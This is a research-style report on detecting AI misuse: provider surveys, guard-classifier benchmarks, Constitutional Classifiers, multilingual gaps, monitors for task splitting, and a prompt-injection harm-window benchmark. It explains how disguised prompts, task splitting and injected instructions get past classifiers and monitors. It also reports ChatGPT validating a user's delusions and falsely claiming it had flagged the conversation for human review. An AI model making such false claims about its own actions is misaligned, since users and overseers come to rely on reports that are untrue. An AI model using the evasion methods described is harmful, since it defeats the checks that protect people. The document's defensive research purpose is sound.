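The survey ran from April to June 2021. Pfefferkorn sent it to 58 people connected with more than 50 companies and organisations, and analysed answers from 13 people at 11 of them. These 11 providers' services ranged from a link-sharing site with about 2,000 monthly users to WhatsApp, with about two billion. The questions covered which techniques each provider used, what metadata it examined, which kinds of abuse users could report, and which technique it found most useful against each of 12 kinds of abuse.

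All 13 respondents said their service used abuse reports. Nine said it scanned content automatically, and nine said it used metadata. The nine who reported using metadata all used IP addresses, account names and the frequency of actions, and all used metadata against spam and bots. Only a minority used it against hate speech or material about self-harm.

The table shows how many respondents chose each technique as the most useful. The other respondents did not know, did not answer or said that the question did not apply.

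| Type of abuse | Automated content scanning | Metadata | User reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse imagery | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Other child sexual exploitation, such as grooming | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Spam | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Phishing and malware | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Bots and inauthentic behaviour | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| False or misleading information | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Terrorism | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Pornography | 2 | 1 | 4 |
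| Copyright and similar infringement | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Hate speech | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Self-harm | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Harassment and threats | 1 | 1 | 7 |

User reports came first for nine of the 12 types. Child sexual abuse imagery was the clear exception. This may be partly because hash-matching can recognise a known image without judging its context, although it cannot recognise a new one. Pfefferkorn mentions another possible reason, that some recipients want such images and will not complain, but says it is unclear how much of the result this explains. Stanford FSI's *Why Encryption and Online Safety Go Hand-in-Hand*, a plain-language summary of the survey, concludes that encryption probably harms detection of this kind of abuse the most, and that what works best against it does not work best against other kinds.

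The sample is so small that one or two different answers would change several of the rankings. Many respondents came through personal contacts, and the survey did not define "most useful". It measured opinions about techniques, not how much abuse each technique caught. Other companies have reported different findings. YouTube, for example, said that automated systems flagged the vast majority of spam comments in the second half of 2020.

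The rankings also mix services that scan content with services that do not or cannot. The nine that did scan ranked scanning first for phishing and malware and child exploitation, as well as abuse imagery, and ranked metadata first for bots. But even these nine ranked user reports first for seven types of abuse, including harassment and hate speech.

### Why user reports carry over poorly to AI services

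Abuse is reported only if somebody sees it and objects. Harassment almost by definition has such a person, since the target receives the message and can report it. Somebody who asks an AI model for a phishing email wants the answer, and usually nobody else is in the conversation to report it. The closest parallel on older services is the willing recipient of abuse imagery.

A person who receives a phishing email sees only the finished text, and may not know that an AI model wrote it or which company made the model. They are more likely to complain to their bank, their email provider or the police than to the AI company. Even if the complaint reaches the right AI company, its staff still have to match the text to a stored conversation, and some business customers' conversations are not stored.

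Reports can be unreliable even when many people see the content. Pfefferkorn cites a Twitter pilot in three countries that let users report misinformation, but only about 10% of the reports were actionable. Reporting menus also have gaps, and only eight of the surveyed services let users report child sexual abuse imagery from within the app.

Some people can still report what happens in an AI chat. A business that builds a product on a model may notice what its customers are doing, and a relative may read a conversation left open on a shared computer. Users can also complain about how the model has treated them, but they need a working channel to do so. In 2025 Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner, found that the reporting channel ChatGPT had offered him did not exist.

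Over about three weeks and more than a million words, ChatGPT encouraged Brooks to believe that he had discovered a revolutionary mathematical formula and that the world's technological infrastructure was in danger. When he realised that the chatbot had been feeding his delusions, it told him that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now" so that OpenAI could review it, and later that the conversation had been marked for human review as a serious incident (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*).

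Wilkins reports in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT* that when Brooks asked for proof, ChatGPT said the conversation had automatically triggered a critical moderation flag and that it would also trigger one manually. These claims were false. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who studied the full conversation, writes that the model could neither start a human review nor access the system that flags conversations for OpenAI. He had found the claims so convincing that he asked the company whether ChatGPT had gained these abilities since he left, and OpenAI confirmed that it had not.

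A language model can write "I have reported this" even when no reporting function is connected to it. This false assurance may be worse for the user than no answer, because someone who believes a report has gone through has less reason to send a real one.

Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support staff repeatedly, including excerpts from the conversation. Nolan reports that the replies were largely generic, with advice on personalisation settings, and that nobody passed the case to the safety team. Adler says OpenAI already had classifiers that could detect that ChatGPT was validating Brooks too much, but that their signal was not connected to the rest of its safety process. OpenAI responded that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the model responds to people in distress. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reports that Brooks later sued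 the company.

Brooks was persistent and articulate, and he had the entire conversation in front of him, which most victims of AI misuse never will, but his reports still achieved nothing. He was not misusing ChatGPT, so his case doesn't measure how much misuse goes unreported.

### Whom behavioural signals miss, and whom they wrongly group

SynchroTrap ignored clusters of fewer than 200 accounts because Facebook had found that nearly all the accounts in larger clusters were malicious. Such a rule reduces false positives but misses small operations. A clustering system has nothing to compare when a single person asks one dangerous question. The Tumbler Ridge attacker had a second ChatGPT account, but two accounts are far too few to stand out as a coordinated group.

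Operations run by people can also be harder to find than automated ones. *TrollMagnifier*, a paper on state-sponsored accounts on Reddit, describes these accounts as harder to detect than those used for fraud and spam. The state-sponsored accounts join discussions with one another and with real users to push a narrative.

Lowering the minimum group size would bring in more innocent groups. Most IP addresses used to log in to Facebook had fewer than 100 users a day, but a few had more than 100,000. A shared address may belong to a university, a mobile network or a public access point. SynchroTrap requires accounts to share an address and also to act at about the same time, repeatedly over a period. Students in a large lecture course could still meet these conditions if they opened the same chatbot from the campus network every Tuesday at ten.

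The way clusters form can make this worse. If account A resembles B, and B resembles C, then A and C end up in the same cluster even if they have nothing in common. A reviewer who looks only at the cluster's size may mistake a chain of coincidental resemblances for a conspiracy.

Another limitation is that SynchroTrap did not detect malicious actions in real time. It combined daily comparisons over a longer period, such as a week. Facebook could cancel fraudulent Likes afterwards, but an AI company cannot take back instructions that somebody has already read.

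### What AI companies can and cannot take from this

SynchroTrap's results for logins and photo uploads apply most directly to AI misuse monitoring, because both relied on shared IP addresses and timing, which an AI company can also record. Together they accounted for 350 of the 1,156 campaigns. The economic reasoning holds too. Someone who runs hundreds of accounts to mass-produce scam messages or carry out illicit distillation also has limited machines and probably a deadline, so their accounts are likely to act alike.

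SynchroTrap detected the other 806 campaigns because the accounts converged on the same Page, app or Instagram user. A conversation with a chatbot usually has no such target. The nearest equivalent is a set of accounts sending similar prompts, but a company has to process the content to notice the similarity. An AI company would therefore have to rely on a less exact signal than the one that exposed most of SynchroTrap's campaigns.

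Shared IP addresses, like account history, are less informative when people reach a model through another company's product. All of a popular app's traffic may come from the same servers, so a detector built for Facebook logins could wrongly flag the app as a campaign.

SNARE's error rates come from 2007 email, so they are only an analogy. Its pattern of errors is more likely to recur, because any monitor that relies on history will have the least data on new customers, who include both ordinary people trying a service and banned users coming back.

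The survey's ranking of techniques should not be applied to AI at all, since user reports rank where they do because recipients can complain. Without such recipients, a provider must choose between reading content and analysing metadata. Metadata was not the outright first choice for any type of abuse among the 13 respondents, but those who preferred user reports were not asked for their second choice.

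Encrypted messaging is also an imperfect parallel because a messaging company can deliver a message without being able to read it, whereas an AI company's computers ordinarily have to process a prompt to answer it. Most AI companies can therefore examine behaviour as well as content. The parallel is closer for business customers whose contracts prevent the provider from keeping their prompts, because investigators may then have only timing, volume and payment records.

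How well these methods work also depends on the kind of harm. A few fraudulent Likes are worthless, so forcing a seller to work slowly prevents most of the damage. The same is true of spam and, to a large extent, of distillation. But slowing down someone who needs only a single answer about a pathogen does not prevent most of the damage.

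## Controlled tests of classifiers that judge a single prompt or response

Someone who needs only one dangerous answer leaves no pattern of behaviour to analyse, so to stop them a provider has to recognise the harm in a single prompt, its response or both. Researchers can test how well classifiers do this by giving them prompts and responses that people or other models have already labelled harmful or harmless.

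### How a classifier learns a policy

Training starts with a written policy of what the provider forbids. *SingGuard* (2026), from the Chinese company Ant Group, describes the process for a guard model, a language model trained to judge whether prompts and responses are safe. Its default policy lists more than 80 types of harm. The developers gathered about 2.5 million text examples and 600,000 examples with images. Some came from public datasets, which they relabelled to fit their policy. Language models wrote others to fill gaps, including harmless requests to contrast with the harmful ones. Several models labelled the unlabelled examples, and the developers kept only those on which the models agreed. These labels matched human judgments of whether an example was safe slightly more than 90% of the time, so nearly one in ten may be wrong.

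Developers train the guard model to produce the correct verdict on examples that are each paired with a policy. It therefore learns what counts as harm from the rules and examples they thought to include. Operators can add rules to SingGuard later without retraining it, but harms that no active rule covers "may still be labeled safe".

*LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested whether three models' verdicts change when a relevant rule is missing. The researchers gave the models a list of rules and examples that broke them, then deleted only the rule that each example broke. Qwen3-4B, a small general model, changed its verdict to safe in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned before answering. DynaGuard-8B, a specialised guard model, did so in 36%. With the whole policy deleted, all three models mostly judged the examples safe.

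Li and colleagues count these changes as correct, because a model that follows a policy should allow whatever the policy does not forbid. But a misuse monitor that works this way will usually miss a harm that the policy's writers forgot to include. DynaGuard's lower figure suggests that the model relied on what it had learned in training, so it might catch a forgotten harm if its training examples happened to include something similar.

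Missing training examples can also weaken a classifier. *ExpGuard* (2026) reports that the F1 score of a guard model for specialised fields fell from 93.3% to 85.3% on prompts from those fields when it was trained without examples from them. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high.

### Specialised products and general models

The "bitter lesson" is the idea that general methods with more computing power tend to beat specialised ones. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) found that this applies to monitoring. Its benchmark, BELLS, varies prompts by how harmful they are and by whether the user disguises the request.

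It has 990 direct prompts, divided equally into benign, borderline and harmful. The harmful prompts cover 11 categories, with 30 in each. The researchers also created more than 5,000 disguised prompts. They tested five specialised products and Meta's guard model Llama Guard 4, which they tried only on direct prompts. For comparison, they asked six general models to answer 1 if a prompt was harmful and 0 if it was benign.

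| System | Recall on direct harmful prompts | False-positive rate on benign prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 86% | 10.6% |
| GPT-4 | 85% | 1.5% |
| Grok 2 | 83% | 7.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 83% | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 75% | 0.7% |
| NeMo (product) | 86% | 18.9% |
| Lakera Guard (product) | 67% | 10.1% |
| Llama Guard 4 (guard model) | 63% | not reported |
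| LangKit (product) | 23% | 6.3% |
| Prompt Guard (product) | 5% | 0.6% |
| LLM Guard (product) | 1% | 0.0% |

The recall figures are averages over the 11 categories. NeMo's high recall fits the paper's argument, because it gives a general model, GPT-3.5, a more elaborate prompt. NeMo also flagged nearly one in five benign prompts.

LLM Guard caught about 80% of the disguised harmful prompts but almost none of the direct ones. (Judging by the paper's breakdown by category, its summary table appears to have these two columns swapped.) It had apparently learned to recognise the disguise instead of the harm. The comparison is somewhat unfair to LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, which specialise in detecting jailbreaks, but Mariaccia and colleagues argue that a real misuse filter has to deal with both kinds of prompt. GPT-4 may also have had a small advantage, since it produced the initial labels for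 the prompts, which people then reviewed.

BELLS tested prompts only, so it measures whether a system recognises a harmful request, not whether anyone received a harmful answer. A separate test compared each model's verdict on a prompt with its response when given that prompt directly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was inconsistent on about 30% of prompts and Mistral Large on more than half. In these cases, the model often answered a question it had classified as harmful. A separate check can therefore be useful even when the same model carries it out.

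The researchers ran the tests in January and February 2025, and the general models they used are now several generations old. Newer general models would probably score higher, though the makers of the specialised products have also had time to improve them.

### The cost of checking every query

A reader commenting on the researchers' blog post, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, objected that it underestimated the cost of monitoring. The reader argued that using a model to monitor itself roughly doubles a provider's computing bill, and that companies already know larger monitors work better but don't consider them worth the price for general use. The post had described frontier models as relatively inexpensive, but the reader said that the total cost matters, not the cost per query, and that the total is very high on a large service.

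The researchers replied that a provider could use a smaller model from the same family as the monitor, such as Claude Sonnet to watch Claude Opus. They guessed that this would add about 10% to the cost but had not tested it. The post also describes a vote among three general models, which raised the best detection rate from 90% to 94% on a sample of 100 prompts, a small gain for running three monitors instead of one.

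The same reader suspected that the benign prompts were too obviously harmless to reveal excessive flagging. One is a question about what to do about a snake bite, which few classifiers would flag. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, even a monitor with GPT-4's scores would produce more than 1,700 false flags for each true one.

### What the response adds

A harmful prompt often gets a harmless answer because the model refuses. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) compares the harmfulness labels of prompts and responses in 41,944 pairs from several models. The two labels agreed in only 50.46% of pairs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.06. The exact figures depend on which prompts and models the researchers chose, but a prompt alone cannot show whether a particular model gave harmful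 help. A monitor that counts every harmful prompt as successful misuse will therefore overstate the harm done.

Classifiers trained on prompts did poorly at judging the exchange. Classifiers trained on complete responses did nearly as well when given only the first third of a response, which suggests that a provider can often stop a harmful answer partway through.

SingGuard compares guard models on a benchmark that tests requests and answers separately, and it also finds a difference between judging the two. Llama Guard 3 Vision's F1 score dropped from 0.55 on requests to 0.23 on answers. The largest SingGuard model, which was trained with separate labels for requests and answers, had a smaller drop, from 0.99 to 0.90.

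### Harmful material inside harmless tasks

Users sometimes supply harmful material with a harmless instruction. Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, tested how models handle such requests. They used a language model without safety training to write harmful texts, and kept the 1,357 that OpenAI's Moderation API, a content classifier, marked as harmful. These covered ten categories, including violence, hate and self-harm. They then paired each text with nine ordinary tasks, such as translating, summarising or polishing it, and gave the resulting 12,213 requests to each of nine models.

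| Model | Average share of responses marked harmful |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.8% |
| Qwen3 | 43.8% |
| Vicuna | 43.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 21.7% |
| Gemma | 11.8% |
| Llama 2 | 8.7% |
| Llama 3 | 4.3% |

Newer models were not consistently more cautious, and GPT-5.2 produced more harmful responses than the older GPT-4 Turbo. The rate of harmful output also varied by task, averaging 51% for translation, 40% for summarising, and only 7% for writing new posts on the text's topic.

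These rates are approximate because the Moderation API also judged the responses, and it agreed with human annotators only about 80% of the time. How much of this output is misuse is also debatable. A court, journalist or content moderator may need an accurate translation of an extremist text, although Chu and colleagues compare the models with professional translators, whose code of ethics requires them to refuse material that could harm the public.

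The study shows why a monitoring classifier has to read the material as well as the instruction. "Translate this document" is the same request whether the document is a recipe or a guide to making weapons. An output-only monitor can detect that the translated guide is harmful, which a monitor that reads only the instruction cannot, but it cannot determine whether the model supplied dangerous knowledge or translated something the user already had. Chu and colleagues scored how closely the harmful responses followed the user's text on a scale of 1 to 5, and translations averaged 4.9. A content monitor can make this comparison because it has both texts.

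The researchers also tested four external safeguards and found that their detection rates could fall by at least 25 percentage points depending on how the harmful material was presented. Explicitly telling a model to check the material for safety before starting the task substantially reduced harmful responses.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published the most detailed evidence on classifiers that read a response together with its prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the company's first system, which used one classifier for prompts and another for responses. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of what is and isn't allowed. In automated tests, the system cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation.

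In further tests, Anthropic found that the output-only classifier could miss answers that were clearly harmful only when read with the prompt. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the pair of classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It checks the prompt first, then keeps checking the prompt and response together as the model writes.

This worked but was 50% more expensive to run, so in the researchers' next version a small classifier screened all traffic and passed about 10% to a larger one. The small classifier could only pass an exchange on, not block it, so its false positives did little harm. The final version replaced the small classifier with an activation probe, which is far cheaper to run, and passed on about 5.5% of traffic.

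To compare the systems, Anthropic had people try to break through each one to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the questions.

| System | Attempts per high-risk vulnerability found | Share of real traffic refused | Computing cost (first system = 100) |
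|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | about 53,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | about 113,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | about 114,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Activation probe, then a classifier | about 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The first system's refusal rate is lower than the 0.38% given above because Cunningham and colleagues built and tuned their own version of the system.

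Reading the response in context seems to have doubled the effort needed to find a serious weakness, and it nearly halved refusals. The evidence on robustness is weaker than the large number of attempts suggests, because the testers found only 13 vulnerabilities in the first system and two in the exchange classifier. If the two systems were equally strong, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The exchange classifier was also a larger model than the one that had previously read the responses, so context may not explain the whole improvement.

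The evidence for reduced computation is much stronger. The final system needed only 3.5% as much computation as the first. If that first system added roughly the same 23.7% as the original, the new one adds less than 1% to the computation needed to run the model. This largely answers the objection to the BELLS study, at least for a narrow set of harms. A provider can use a small classifier to screen every exchange and run the more computationally demanding one only on the few that the small one flags.

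Even a refusal rate of 0.05% comes to about 50,000 refusals per 100 million queries. Nearly all of them are probably mistakes, because requests for help with weapons of mass destruction are so rare.

These results do not measure the monitor's recall, because the number of attempts needed to find a vulnerability depends on the testers' skill and persistence. For example, no one in the paid testing programme completely broke the two-classifier version, but expert testers outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. The classifiers also covered only the four kinds of weapon. Classifiers for fraud or harassment would need different rules and examples, and the boundary between harmful and ordinary requests may be harder to draw.

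### Gaps between languages

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open systems in eleven languages. They used existing test sentences written by native speakers, including hateful statements without slurs, profanity or explicit insults, and harmless sentences that look like hate, such as one that quotes hate speech to criticise it. The table gives results for the two strongest systems.

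| Language | Implicit hate missed by Qwen3Guard 8B | Implicit hate missed by PolyGuard | Harmless sentences flagged by Qwen3Guard 8B | Harmless sentences flagged by PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8.6% | 0.7% | 26.2% | 60.7% |
| Spanish | 9.3% | 4.3% | 30.5% | 63.5% |
| Polish | 18.6% | 2.9% | 31.1% | 63.9% |
| Arabic | 63.4% | 15.9% | 28.7% | 69.0% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 77.1% | 40.0% | 19.9% | 56.7% |

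PolyGuard missed less hate speech mainly because it flagged more text, both hateful and harmless. To account for this, Sabadin and colleagues also measured how often each system scored a hateful sentence higher than a harmless one. Random guessing would achieve 50%. In nine languages, the average rose from 65% for a small version of Qwen3Guard to 81% for both larger models. In Arabic and Hindi written in Latin letters, the larger models achieved only 54% to 59%. The gap between languages was therefore wider for the more capable models.

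With about 140 hateful sentences per language, some gap between languages would appear by chance. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if a system's true error rate were 10% in each of ten languages, a test with 100 cases per language would still show an average gap of 9.2 percentage points between the best and worst results. The gaps in the table are several times larger. A more serious limitation is that the guard models were designed to judge requests to AI models, not hate speech. Two of the three researchers also work for an online safety company.

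Individual native speakers judging the same sentences were far more accurate. Their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and harmless sentences) was 86% in Arabic and 92% in Hindi. The text therefore contained the evidence of harm, so these misses are not a blind spot, and better training in those languages could reduce them.

General-purpose models have the problem too. SingGuard reports that, on one multilingual collection of toxic prompts, GPT-5.1 was right about 97% of the prompts it flagged but caught only 45% of the harmful ones. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) warns that a guard model can score well in English and much worse in other languages simply because its developers never tested its judgement in them.

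### Gaps between media and kinds of harm

Classifiers show similar weaknesses on images. In SingGuard's comparison, Llama Guard 3 Vision scored 0.83 on pornography, 0.19 on violent images and almost zero on pictures of weapons. SingGuard's models scored above 0.95 on weapons, so the pictures contained enough information to classify them. No system exceeded 0.88 on hateful memes, where a classifier has to understand the picture, the words on it and the group they refer to. Ant Group designed this comparison and its models scored highest on average, but the large differences among the competing models are still informative.

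A picture and a caption that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. A provider that uses one classifier for images and another for text would miss such a combination, because neither classifier receives both. SingGuard includes a benchmark with examples of this kind. It covers still images and text, but not audio or video.

Image classifiers also have trouble when the policy changes. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) points out that developers usually train and test them under one fixed policy, which doesn't show how they would perform under another. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tested this and found that many models could recognise a risky image but often failed to change their verdict when a different policy applied.

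Results vary just as widely by category of harm. In BELLS, all six general models caught every direct prompt about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm, while LLM Guard and Prompt Guard caught none. The general models caught only 3% to 30% of requests for expert advice. Lakera Guard and Llama Guard 4 were weaker overall but caught 43% and 47% of these requests. Each category has 30 prompts, so one prompt changes a score by more than three percentage points, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

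The general models may have done poorly on expert advice because of their instructions. They were instructed to judge whether a prompt was harmful but weren't given a list of harmful categories, so they weren't told that requests for expert advice counted. This omission had the same effect as the missing rules in the experiment by Li and colleagues.

### From benchmark scores to real use

Guard models may score well on a public benchmark partly because they were trained on its prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on published prompts and on 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best overall, fell from 91.0% accuracy on the published prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, while one of IBM's models fell by only 6.5 percentage points. Young suspects that some developers had trained their models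 on the published prompts. But the new prompts also used different kinds of disguise, and 135 of the 145 were harmful, so prior training on the published prompts is probably not the only reason for the drop.

Even a new benchmark contains far more misuse than real traffic does. A classifier with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate has an F1 score of 92% if half the cases are harmful, but only about 3% if one in 1,000 is. A benchmark's mix of languages, topics and tasks also affects the score. A classifier will make different errors on a service whose customers mostly translate documents than on one whose customers mostly write software.

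Anthropic avoided part of this problem by running its final system on a month of real traffic. This showed how many queries the system would refuse, but not how many harmful exchanges it let through.

Single-exchange tests also leave out harm that develops over time. BELLS excludes conversations with more than one turn, a limitation that Mariaccia and colleagues acknowledge. A classifier could therefore get a perfect score on BELLS and still miss every case of task splitting.

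## Controlled tests of monitors that follow a whole task or user

To catch task splitting, a monitor has to analyze several requests together, because each one looks harmless on its own. Researchers test such monitors on artificial tasks whose harmful purpose becomes clear only over several messages or conversations, and on harmless tasks with a similar structure.

### What a stateful monitor remembers

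The simplest stateful monitor re-reads everything each time. One of the monitors that Pramod and colleagues tested watches an agent, meaning an AI model that acts through tools such as email or a web browser. It works like this:

1. After every message, a language model receives the conversation so far.
2. The model writes two or three sentences about what the tasks jointly accomplish, then rates how malicious their overall intention is from 1 to 10.
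3. The software repeats this five times and averages the ratings, because they vary.
4. The first time the average reaches the threshold, the monitor flags the conversation.

The score rises because the model has more context, not because the monitor keeps a running total. A request to find employees' email addresses is weak evidence of misuse by itself, but stronger evidence after a request to write to them in the name of the IT department.

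Re-reading the whole conversation after every message takes a lot of computation. For a conversation of 30 messages of 200 tokens each, a monitor that does this processes 93,000 tokens, while one that reads each message once processes 6,000. If the conversation doubles in length, the re-reading monitor processes roughly four times as many tokens.

A monitor that follows a user for months has to discard most of what it reads. It can keep only the latest messages, but then it loses the beginning of a long task. It can instead keep a buffer of the messages that looked most suspicious when they arrived, however old they are. Or it can keep a checklist of which components of a harmful task the user has obtained, and discard the messages themselves.

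### Following one user across conversations

Brown and colleagues argue that a monitor has to follow each user across conversations, because a user splitting up a task can start a new conversation for every request. One of their examples is the man who detonated a vehicle bomb in Las Vegas in January 2025, who had asked ChatGPT whether fireworks were legal in Arizona.

Existing test questions were unsuitable. Weak models without safeguards could already answer many of them, so nobody would need to split them up to get help from a better model. Other questions were hard but not clearly forbidden. Two versions of Claude answered more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, a widely used hazardous-knowledge dataset.

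The researchers therefore had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions in more harmful forms. They kept a new question only if three strong models agreed on the answer, Claude refused to give it, and weak models got it wrong in at least four of five attempts. About 1% of the new questions met these criteria, leaving 50 multiple-choice questions on biology and 15 on cybersecurity.

Task splitting helped a would-be misuser with the biology questions. GPT-5 answered only about 1% of them when asked directly. A weak model did about as well as guessing when it worked alone, but it scored 50.6% when it could ask GPT-5 the questions in parts.

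To test detection, the researchers mixed fragments of the harmful questions with fragments of WMDP questions that models answer freely. They report AUC, the area under the curve of recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counted as half. If three harmful cases score 9, 7 and 4, and two harmless ones score 5 and 2, the harmful case scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Guessing gives an AUC of about 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

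Meta's guard model Llama Guard 3 achieved an AUC of 0.60 when judging fragments of split requests one at a time, compared with 0.71 on jailbreak prompts. Training it on a fifth of the test material raised these figures to 0.76 and 0.89. Even after this training, it rated a harmless fragment as more harmful than a harmful one about a quarter of the time.

In the stateful test, each simulated user had sent between 10 and 400 prompts. The trained Llama Guard scored every prompt, and a buffer kept up to 30 with the highest scores. A model then judged the user from the buffer. When that model was also the trained Llama Guard, its AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. With Llama 3 70B, a larger general model, AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86. Collecting the suspicious prompts seems to help much more when the judge is capable enough to infer what they mean together.

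The buffer also kept its precision when harmful prompts were rare. With one harmful prompt in 1,000 and recall set at 90%, about 14% of its flags were correct, or about six false flags for each true one, against 0.3% for the detector that classified prompts singly. This comparison probably favors the buffer because it classifies users, and a harmful user who sends more harmless prompts still counts as one harmful user. For the other detector, those extra prompts lower the base rate.

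The buffer works only if harmful fragments look slightly more suspicious than most harmless prompts, because a fragment that seems entirely harmless never enters it. Brown and colleagues also found that an attacker who anticipates such a defence can sharply increase its false positives.

### Reading requests as they arrive

*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (Chen, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) tests a monitor that follows a single task. As Pramod and colleagues describe it, after each request the monitor reads the user's requests so far, estimates the probability that the goal is harmful, and stops the conversation if that probability crosses a threshold. Chen and colleagues built their dataset, DecomposedHarm, by splitting harmful tasks for agents into requests that look harmless, and people checked the results. The agent portion has 582 harmful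 and 583 harmless sequences of requests. The harmful sequences contain 3 to 13 requests, with a median of 7.

Chen and colleagues compared ten models as monitors. Small models with carefully written prompts that included worked examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning did better than reasoning models and cost far less. Mixing unrelated harmless requests into the harmful sequences made the harmful task harder to recognise.

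Pramod and colleagues later reran these prompts on two newer models and got less consistent results. With Google's Gemma 4, step-by-step reasoning made the monitor produce 49 to 80 times as much output and raised its AUC by only 0.01 to 0.04. With Alibaba's Qwen3.6, it produced 38 to 113 times as much output and its AUC fell slightly. The prompts with worked examples did worse than the simpler ones. One prompt with worked examples had an AUC of 0.91 with Gemma but gave 15% of harmless tasks the highest possible score, so no threshold could bring its false-positive rate below 15%.

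Inserting a harmless, unrelated request into about half the gaps between harmful ones lowered recall by only one to five percentage points, so a monitor that reads the whole conversation can cope with a moderate amount of unrelated material. The finding about cost was more robust. On split tasks, a Qwen model with only two billion parameters still achieved an AUC of at least 0.90 when it read the full conversation.

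### The harm window

Chen and colleagues gave a monitor full credit for flagging the first request in a harmful sequence, when there may be no sign of harm yet. Other tests give credit for a flag raised after the harm has occurred. Pramod and colleagues therefore ask both whether and when a monitor raises a flag.

The benchmark has 6,219 transcripts of agents at work and covers two threats, task splitting and prompt injection. For task splitting, it uses the sequences in DecomposedHarm. In prompt injection, an outsider hides an instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email, and the agent follows it as if the user had given it.

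| Transcripts | Number |
|---|---|
| Split tasks and comparable harmless tasks | 1,165 |
| Split tasks with unrelated requests mixed in | 582 |
| Split tasks that the agent refuses partway through | 1,644 |
| Injected instructions that the agent follows | 1,881 |
| Injected instructions that the agent ignores | 947 |

The harm window opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. In one transcript of 72 messages, a user gets an agent to steal a company's financial data. At message 14 the agent drafts a deceptive email to employees, which doesn't count as harm because a draft hurts nobody. At message 25 it commits to sending the email. It then collects passwords, logs in as an employee, and sends the data to the thief at message 68. In this transcript, a monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls between messages 25 and 68. The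 median window was ten messages long for split tasks and two for injections, where the agent usually announces the harmful action and then takes it immediately.

Pramod and colleagues placed the window on the agent's side because they think a monitor should watch what the agent does. A hostile message does nothing until an agent acts on it. The message may come from the user, a web page or another agent, and a monitor that looks for hostile text needs a separate detector for each source. The dangerous action is the same whichever source prompted it, so a monitor that judges actions can handle many threats with one check, including threats its designers did not foresee.

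### Judging what the agent does

The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations: 14 prompts for general models and three set-ups of specialised guard models. The table gives the results for five of the prompts run on Gemma 4. The last two columns show how often the first flag fell in the harm window at a false-positive rate of at most 10%.

| What the monitor reads | What it judges | AUC, split tasks | AUC, injections | Flag in window, split tasks | Flag in window, injections |
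|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the agent's current message | The agent's action | 0.90 | 0.92 | 33% | 62% |
| The whole conversation so far | The agent's current action | 0.95 | 0.99 | 43% | 95% |
| Quotations selected from the conversation | How suspicious the agent is | 0.95 | 0.99 | 50% | 90% |
| The whole conversation so far | The overall intention of the tasks | 0.96 | 0.52 | 17% | no usable threshold |
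| User messages and tool results | The probability of a harmful goal | 0.95 | 0.51 | 14% | no usable threshold |

Monitors that judged the content of the conversation matched the best monitors at recognising split tasks, but did little better than chance on injections. Every injection transcript contains the hostile instruction, even when the agent ignores it, so a monitor that checks for malicious content finds it whether or not the agent obeyed. The monitor that judged the overall intention of the tasks gave the highest possible score to 63% of the harmless injection transcripts.

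Changing the question to ask about the agent's current action raised that monitor's AUC on injections from 0.52 to 0.99 and lowered its AUC on split tasks by less than 0.01. The specialised guard models fell between the two groups. Llama Guard 4 scored 0.91 on split tasks and 0.80 on injections, and replacing its list of harms with the benchmark's did not change its injection score. Pramod and colleagues suggest that its categories describe kinds of harmful content, and that none covers an assistant obeying an instruction its user never gave.

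This is strong evidence for judging an agent's actions, at least when the danger comes from outside. The user in an injection attack is a victim, so a provider that flagged every account whose agent had read a hostile email would be investigating the wrong people. Whether the attack succeeds depends on how the agent responds.

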